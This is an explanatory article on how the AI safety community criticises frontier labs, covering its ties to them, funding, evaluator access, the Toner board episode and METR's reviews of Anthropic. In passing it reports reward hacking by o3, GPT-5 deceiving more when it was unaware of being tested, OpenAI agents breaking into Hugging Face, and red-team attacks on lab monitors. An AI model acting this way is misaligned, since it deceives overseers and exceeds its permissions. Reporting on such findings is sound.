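# Public Criticism of Frontier AI Labs by the AI Safety Community

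## How the AI safety community and the frontier labs are connected

The AI safety community is the loose set of researchers, nonprofits, funders and writers who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two groups overlap a good deal. Some of the earliest people to worry about advanced AI later founded companies that build it, and many others in the community have worked at those companies or hope to. Public criticism here means a statement anyone can read that names a lab and faults its conduct, plans or claims. When someone in the community makes such a statement, the lab is often their former employer or a friend's employer.

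The AI safety community is less united than the word "community" suggests. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 poll, sorted people who care about extinction risk into clusters. The largest presence at the polled event came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The commenter listed several clusters outside it: the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence; the protest group PauseAI; academic machine-learning researchers; people who study social and political dangers; and a cluster around Anthropic, which the commenter thought more favorable to racing ahead. Most AI researchers belong to none of these clusters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of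 111 AI experts, found that many of those highly skilled in machine learning had encountered few of the community's core ideas.

### How the labs began

DeepMind, the first of the frontier labs, was founded in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, is on record as largely motivated by AI safety, according to *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with people in the field. The company also looked for funding among people who already discussed superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, another founder, spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI's predecessor helped to run. *DeepMind and Google* describes the lecture as a pretext for a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had roles in the safety community and at DeepMind at the same time. The speaker's note for *Jaan Tallinn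 fireside chat 2020* (2020) lists Tallinn as a co-founder of two organizations that work on existential risk and as a former investor director of DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI followed on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI might do enormous good or damage, and that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-chaired the nonprofit, and donors committed $1 billion. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), a copy of the announcement that the Future of Life Institute posted the same day, calls for AI to be spread as broadly "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page now reads "as possible". The nonprofit later set up a company and partnered with Microsoft.

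Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Altman also disliked each other. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese-language summary of Kevin Roose's reporting for *The Atlantic*, traces the break to 2017, when two OpenAI executives proposed raising money by auctioning rights to the company's future technology to governments. Dario Amodei objected by email that this would feed an arms race, then spent years recording occasions when he thought Altman had been misleading. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such technology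 to any country. Amodei took the familiar route of giving private feedback (unpublished criticism that goes to a lab's staff or leaders) and then leaving.

Lab founders who fear AI say they build it because someone will anyway, so it had better be someone careful. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company also wants a "race to the top", in which a lab that is both careful and commercially successful pushes its rivals to compete on safety. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei made a related case on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, saying that AI will go very differently if its makers are obsessed with safety and that Anthropic has been from the start. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to ex-colleagues that a good example may do little to move rivals when the labs neither trust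 one another nor cooperate, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). That seems a fair worry, since the theory needs competitors who want to copy the leader's caution as well as its products.

### People, money and access

This history led to personal ties between the safety community and the labs. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community. People from the community still join the labs, and one respondent to the 2026 survey remarked that most AI safety fellowships, the short paid programs that train newcomers, "act as internship programmes for the labs". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Others have left the labs, including Steven Adler, who did safety research at OpenAI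 and then co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. McLean notes that contracts limit what some researchers can say about a former employer, in certain cases for life. These include non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticize a company.

The community receives money through grants, shares and donations. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). It once made a grant to OpenAI, and its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held a stake in Anthropic. Lab employees also hold shares in their employers. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or give away most of their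 stock until spring 2027, so a scandal before then would cost them money.

Donations are the newest of these ties and could become the largest. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of stock. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan concludes from this that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on their valuations. The worry is reasonable, but there is still little evidence for it. Berger's figure is a projection and covers all causes. Pollard describes nonprofits preparing for the money, but they work mostly on poverty and animals. In their memos, people at the meeting behind the 2026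 survey also broadly agreed that the field is short of talent more than money. If so, safety groups have less to fear from offending donors than it might seem, though the labs are competing for the same scarce people.

Labs can grant or withdraw access to early models, internal information, meetings, and joint work at will. Outside organizations that test a lab's models or review its risk reports can do little without this access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that, Stan reports, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Such an investigation is valuable, and reading OpenAI's published documents could not replace it. But the investigators need the company's invitation, and they would presumably like to be invited again.

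Each of these ties can create a conflict of interest, meaning something that could bias a person's judgment, whether or not it does. A researcher who hopes to work at a lab next year may delay a critical post even if nobody has threatened them. This is self-censorship, which means withholding criticism because one expects a penalty.

The basic dispute is over how much weight to give critics with ties to the labs. They know the most, because they have read the internal documents, used the unreleased models and sat in the meetings, but they also have the most to lose. Outsiders risk less by speaking but have to work from what the labs publish and what leaks. Dismissing every critic with ties would discard most of the informed testimony, though insiders say only what they feel able to say. Ties don't always discourage criticism. Adler, who told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic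 the company most likely to get everyone killed, had previously worked for Anthropic's main rival and did not name the researchers. That doesn't make the statement false, but it is a reason to ask about a critic's ties when the criticism is harsh as well as when it is mild.

### The forms that public criticism takes

Forum posts are the easiest way to criticize a lab publicly. Much of the community's argument takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can publish a case against a lab in an afternoon and expect objections the same day. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* is typically blunt. It argues that safety work inside a lab helps the lab make more useful products and gives it a reputation that attracts idealistic recruits, and that managers can reassign safety researchers to other work and fire them if they refuse.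 Posts like this reach people who might take such jobs, but rarely anyone else.

Papers take months and usually claim less than other criticism, but researchers have to show their method, and companies find documented evidence harder to dismiss than opinion. A scorecard, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grades several labs on the same criteria, so no company can complain of being singled out. However, whoever picks the criteria determines much of the result.

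Open letters carry weight because of who signs them. The text has to be short and general enough for all the signers to accept, as with the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Zarkesh wrote alone, to former colleagues, so that letter had room for an argument.

Readers take a resignation statement as a sign of sincerity because the writer has given something up. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X a decision to leave Anthropic because of concern about human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. They also note that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week, so Coxon's post can't account for all of the attention. A person can resign from a given job only once, and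 loses access by doing so. A press interview requires less sacrifice and reaches as many people, but the journalist chooses which statements to publish.

All of these try to persuade by giving reasons. A protest works mainly by showing numbers and resolve, and its demand has to be short. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI autonomously. Coxon spoke there, so the same person may well use both argument and protest. A lawsuit goes further and asks a court to compel something. It needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, and "this company is endangering everyone" generally isn't one, but it can force a company to hand over documents that critics couldn't get by posting on a forum. Musk, once co-chair of OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its turn toward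 profit.

### What a safety framework is

Much of the criticism concerns safety frameworks, the published policies in which labs say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic first published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The lab names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and describes tests that would reveal it in a model. It then sets out the safeguards it will put in place before it releases a model with that ability or trains a stronger one.

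Labs' frameworks give critics specific commitments to check. It is easier to show that a company did not run a test by the date it promised than to prove that the company is reckless. The frameworks' weakness is that the lab writes them, usually runs the tests, and can revise the text. Participants in the 2026 meeting broadly agreed that current frameworks and testing practices are necessary but insufficient, and wanted independent oversight and more systematic disclosure.

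People in the field have argued about responsible scaling policies from the beginning, and their ties to the labs show in the debate. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee and one of McLean's interviewees, complained that Conjecture, a London AI company, was attacking sensible proposals such as these policies for not going far enough. The complaint might be sound, and Hubinger surely knew more about how such policies work than most of their opponents did.

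### How far the field disagrees about the labs

McLean's interviews with 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024 are an early record of what the AI safety community thought of the companies it had helped to create. Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, arguing that the three had brought advanced AI closer and started a race that rewards cutting corners. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Jamie Bernardi disagreed in part, saying that OpenAI might be good overall because its release of ChatGPT had given the public experience of the technology and alerted policymakers to it.

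Three respondents said the community was too close to the labs. Adam Gleave wanted more voices free of corporate interests, for example in universities, and said the field should not be afraid to criticize companies that do too little for safety. The community mostly plays an "inside game", joining the companies to influence them, whereas environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies from outside. Filan found it hard to tell which approach works better. Three people thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause.

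The sample was small, and McLean did not put every topic to every person. "Five of 17" therefore means that at least five held the view and thought it worth raising. The other twelve did not necessarily disagree. Some of the 17 also had ties to the labs or to other organizations in the field. Besides Hubinger at Anthropic, they included Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit where McLean worked. Nobody from MIRI was available.

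The February 2026 survey is larger, with 59 respondents, all attending an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. They favored advocacy, policy and governance, and "corporate advocacy" when asked which kinds of work most deserved more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Three people in McLean's interviews had complained that the movement underrated public outreach and policy, so opinion may have shifted, although different people answered different questions.

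The organizers did not ask what respondents thought of the labs, and no newer count replaces McLean's. One critic in the comments guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five other clusters had decent representation. The most uncompromising opponents of the labs tend to be in MIRI's circle and PauseAI. McLean's sample had no one from MIRI, so the published figures probably understate the field's hostility to the labs.

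## Deciding whether to speak: access and influence against accountability

Someone who thinks badly of a lab may still have good reasons not to criticize it publicly. The usual one is to keep their access, which the lab can withdraw at any time and seems likely to withdraw after a hostile post. The reason to speak is accountability. If everyone who knows what goes on inside the labs stays on good terms with them, the public hears only from the labs and from people who have to guess.

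### The case for withholding criticism

By 2022, people in the community were arguing for restraint on the grounds that the labs were supporting safety work voluntarily. The labs employ well-funded safety teams, let them use the newest models, and listen to proposals for stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Those in favor of restraint argued that if the community attacked the labs, it might lose all of this and would gain little in return.

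Evaluators worry that criticizing a lab could lose them access, though their worry doesn't show how readily a lab would withdraw it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine AI systems they were using internally. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that any company could drop out partway without the public learning of it. METR allowed this because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

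Supporters of restraint also say that insiders listen to people they trust. A researcher who has worked with a lab's safety staff for a year can point out a flaw and have someone look at it that afternoon, while the same point from a known opponent goes to the communications department. Most organizations probably work like that, but public critics can get a response too. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei answered at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, and wrote that something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticized a company of that size almost every day. He conceded nothing about Anthropic's basic strategy. He also described Calvin's comments as honest and constructive,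 so even this reply may have depended on some trust.

Another part of the argument against speaking out is that criticism hurts most at companies whose staff care about safety. If it makes those companies slow down, or makes their most careful employees quit, companies that care less will take the lead. In 2022 the fear was that this would benefit Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. A broader worry is that AI researchers with no strong view on safety would come to see the whole safety field as a threat to their livelihood.

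Criticism would have to slow a lab a great deal to give a competitor the lead. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, formerly of Open Philanthropy, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026, but they did so after a run of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Some critics also want careful employees to quit, because they think safety staff make a reckless company look respectable. Whether criticism alienates ordinary AI researchers is harder to test. Cotra notes that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now think the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon, so years of criticism evidently haven't made them unwilling to consider such concerns.

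One objection to public criticism is that it discourages labs from being candid. An early campaign against responsible scaling policies ran advertisements that quoted lab leaders admitting that AI could go catastrophically wrong. One objector on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the situation to a repeated game, in which it makes sense to cooperate as long as the other player does. On this view, a lab that has published a safety policy and talked openly about extinction is cooperating, and using its own words against it gives it a reason to say less next time. Someone more sympathetic to the campaign replied that the labs had already defected by building systems that they themselves thought might kill everyone. This person said that readers of the advertisements would be angry because the leaders' conduct didn't match their beliefs, and that such anger seemed fair.

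Both people in that exchange thought the public should know about the risk. They disagreed about what a lab has to do to count as cooperating, which game theory can't settle. The prediction about candor is easier to check, and so far it looks wrong. The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, after years of this sort of criticism, though they might have spoken even more freely without it.

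### What silence costs

The simplest reply to the case for restraint is that access has no value until someone uses it. A researcher who stays quiet this year to keep a place at next year's meeting can give the same reason next year. Saving one's credibility for a decisive moment can make sense, but a person who hasn't decided in advance what would count as one will probably let it pass. Researchers can also use access without publishing criticism, however. According to METR's list of its publications, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix those whether or not anyone criticized it publicly.

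Readers may also take silence for approval. This risk is small for most individuals, because hardly anyone notices when a particular researcher has not criticized Anthropic. It is larger for an organization whose name the lab uses. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and gave METR as the example. Anthropic's follow-up, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also mentions several reviews that METR had already done. Readers of such an announcement will reasonably assume that METR would speak up if something were badly wrong.

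The objection that seems hardest to answer is that outsiders can't tell whether an adviser is holding back criticism to preserve influence or because they have grown too fond of people at the lab. The adviser may find it hard to tell too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this charge against METR, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works out of a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

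METR deserves some credit for disclosing the ties, but readers still can't tell which judgments they affected. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but that part of its list doesn't mention friendship. An adviser who wants to stay quiet and remain credible could write down beforehand what would make them speak, and leave the note with someone who has no connection to the lab.

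### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a researcher's access to a lab reduces risk to the world by 3 units, and publishing a criticism would raise the chance of losing that access by 30 percentage points. The expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units. The researcher thinks the criticism has a 5% chance of changing the lab's conduct, which would reduce risk by 10 units, so the expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. Staying silent is therefore better by 0.4 units. Publishing would break even if the chance of success were 9%, because 0.09 × 10 = 0.9.

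Suppose nine other researchers are in the same position, and each does the same calculation and stays quiet. If all ten published separately, with independent 5% chances of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, which still wouldn't outweigh ten times the loss. A joint statement might do much better. For example, it might have a 60% chance of success and add only 10 percentage points to each signer's risk, because a lab that dropped ten outside experts at once would attract attention.

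| Invented case | Added risk of losing access | Total expected cost | Chance of winning the change | Expected gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 30 points | 0.9 | 5% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Ten critics, separately | 30 points each | 9.0 | about 40% | 4.0 | −5.0 |
| Ten critics, together | 10 points each | 3.0 | 60% | 6.0 | +3.0 |

The ten critics do best by speaking together, but whoever speaks before the others have committed faces the odds of a lone critic. Even in an organized group, each signer gives up 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units of expected access, so a signature is worth adding only if it raises the chance of success by at least 3 percentage points. Someone asked to be the tenth name on a letter may well think it adds less than that. If several people reason this way, the letter will have too few signatures to be likely to work. An organizer can help by collecting signatures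 privately and publishing the letter only once there are enough.

Changing the inputs can reverse the answer for a lone critic. If the access is worth 1 unit instead of 3, perhaps because the lab never acts on what the researcher tells it, the expected loss falls to 0.3 and the researcher should speak. The same is true if the added risk is 10 points instead of 30. The calculation also leaves out any harm from silence. If silence leads people to trust the lab more than they should, and the harm from that exceeds 0.4 units, the researcher should speak even at the original odds. The critic's personal losses are also left out, such as the lab jobs that some critics say they have given up.

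### Helen Toner and the OpenAI board

Helen Toner had access that a chief executive can't simply revoke. An AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), she sat from 2021 on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI and could fire Sam Altman. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Its central idea is the costly signal, which CSET's summary defines as a statement or action that brings the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it fails to follow through. A public commitment to test one's models is an example.

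The trouble came from a case study of how companies release language models. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers had welcomed GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's risks, but that it had done less to convince others of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. The paper also criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot Claude.

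Altman met Toner about the paper and reprimanded her in an email. Futurism, relaying reporting by *The New York Times*, says Altman wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The complaint had some basis, since a director has duties to the organization and a regulator could quote a director's published doubts against it. But Altman also tried to remove Toner from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which relays reporting by the same newspaper. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports Toner's later accusation that Altman lied to other directors to try to get her removed, and notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

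The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within five days. Early coverage treated the quarrel over the paper as the main trigger. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, thought the paper was a pretext. The directors had been unable to agree on new members, and removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority to appoint friendly ones. This is an outsider's inference, but it explains why Altman would care so much about one page of a policy paper.

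In Toner's own account, the paper played a smaller part. In the 2024 interview that Hetzner describes, Toner said the directors were already "talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" when the alleged lying began, and that it gave them one more reason to distrust Altman. In May 2026, a jury hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched Toner's video testimony. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reported that Toner said the events leading to the firing began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, came forward with serious concerns about Altman. Toner testified that a pattern of behavior, rather than any single act, led to the firing. Daily Journal also reports testimony about a long pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

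Toner has an obvious interest in denying that the firing grew out of a personal quarrel. But Robertson and colleagues found her account similar to the testimony of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, although Murati wanted Altman back and faulted the board for following a process nobody could trust. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board afterward, said an outside review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's current leaders and Toner therefore agree that a dispute about safety policy did not cause Altman's firing. The paper probably affected the timing and hardened some opinions.

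Altman tried to remove Toner from the board over a fairly mild passage in a policy paper she wrote, and she was off the board by the end of the year. This supports the claim that labs punish criticism. But Toner had a vote on Altman's job while the board was deadlocked, so he had much more reason to fight her than a lab has to fight an outside researcher.

### Evaluators who published unwelcome findings

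Outside evaluators are closer to the ordinary case, since they depend on access, have no vote, and sometimes find embarrassing things. For a while their findings reached the public largely through the labs' own documents. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reported that when METR asked the model to make a program run faster, it rewrote the timer so that the program always looked fast (ARI, *Reward Hacking*, 2025). Later that year, the GPT-5 system card included a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and it was more prone to deceive when it didn't, according to the think tank AEI.

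OpenAI deserves credit for printing both findings, but a lab that publishes an evaluator's results in its own document also chooses how much to include and in what context. METR says some earlier arrangements required it to submit its reports for review and approval. It published a separate report on GPT-5, with redactions. Sato, a METR employee, wrote on LessWrong that these covered some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement with the labs. A lab that shut it out would offend a government, so its experience is little evidence of the risks a nonprofit runs.

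METR's pilot in early 2026 had looser terms. The four companies could not veto the public report, though they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the redacted material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting details were removed without a note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably right in May, when the report came out, but it became less true in September, when Anthropic and other companies publicly pledged to work with outside evaluators, which gave them a reason to keep working with some.

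#### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's dealings with Anthropic are the best available test of whether a lab punishes an evaluator for criticism. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews them. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it could tell they were tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. Anthropic had cooperated fully. According to METR's full review (2026), it supplied the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also gave its opinion on whether the redactions in the public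 version were justified.

The next review, by METR (2026) in May, was harsher. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before automating it completely. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

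Anthropic kept working with METR. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI also kept working with METR. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. For criticism of this sort, the 30-point risk in the worked example looks much too high.

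But METR had accepted Anthropic's overall verdict each time, which makes its criticism easier for Anthropic to tolerate. These reviews don't show how a lab would treat an evaluator who called a model too dangerous to use. If a lab didn't invite a critic back, there would also be little public trace, so the known cases probably make the labs look more tolerant than they are.

#### The dispute over the August 2026 report

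In autumn 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on different terms. The one on misaligned behavior, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20. It says the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an agreement that predated the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz summarized the review as questioning the methods and affirming that the risk was low.

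The more awkward findings came on November 5, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold without Anthropic acknowledging it.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how much the wording mattered. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of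 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was defensible but less informative than its private report, and only someone with access to that report could have pointed this out.

On the same day, METR published its own study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a notice at the start of the study, METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who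 fear a race between labs should take that reason seriously, but it could cover nearly anything interesting about how a lab does research, and readers cannot check how broadly Anthropic applied it.

Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders could spot any who were too friendly to the labs. The November study fell well short of that, and its readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment. Gyges is also right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, which can revoke the access at its discretion. Even so, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold.

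## Examining financial ties: Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it did not risk losing money from Anthropic when it questioned the company's warning threshold. But much of the safety field depends on grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has had ties to two frontier labs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant and got a seat on OpenAI's board. Its main donors and one of its co-founders later acquired ties to Anthropic. People who distrust the safety community often treat this history as proof that its opinions have been bought. The public record supports some of their suspicions much better than others.

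### The OpenAI grant and the board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was recommending $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

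Open Philanthropy valued the board seat more than anything the money would buy. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to an organization that was trying to build transformative AI, was good at it, and employed leading researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Open Philanthropy expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), more policy analysis and good basic research.

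This forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up very well. The weak point is how Open Philanthropy chose its partner. At the end of the same page, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and it did not say whether these included Amodei's and Christiano's. Open Philanthropy was unusually frank in disclosing these ties, and a skeptical reader in 2017 had everything needed to discount its judgment. But disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest, and the grant was, by Open Philanthropy's own account, much larger than those it had made to other groups working on AI risk.

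Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Dario and Daniela Amodei both became vice presidents at OpenAI after he joined, but by 2021 they had left and were starting Anthropic. If he had stayed on the board, he would have been overseeing one company while his wife, Daniela, helped run a competitor.

Open Philanthropy had said it would ask, at the end of the three years, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Outsiders still can't tell whether it did. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky, wrote that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the commenter was unsure what could legally be made public. Another remembered hearing that the board seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept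 secret. That claim is hearsay, and outsiders can't assess the changes without knowing what they were.

The same discussion covered whether the $30 million had accelerated OpenAI. Critics thought that without it OpenAI would have had to accept worse terms elsewhere or run fewer expensive experiments. The person who had reread the messages thought OpenAI would have raised money and set up its for-profit company a little earlier than 2019. That seems more likely, because OpenAI's founding donors had already promised $1 billion and the grant was only 3% of that. But if the money was too small to do much harm, whether the grant was justified depends on the board seat, and the evidence about the seat is secret.

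### The Anthropic investments

Dustin Moskovitz was one of the investors who together put $124 million into Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an earlier investor in DeepMind, led the round. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, attending meetings without a vote, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and another large backer of safety work, invested $500 million in Anthropic, and after FTX collapsed its estate sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers, Fortune reported.

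Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic did not go through Open Philanthropy, and one forum commenter said that calling it a conflict of interest was a big stretch. That may be right legally, but Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away, so a grantee thinking of publicly criticizing Anthropic had reason to wonder how they would feel about it.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit to the *Times*, which said only that the stake would be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and the other frontier labs should slow down.

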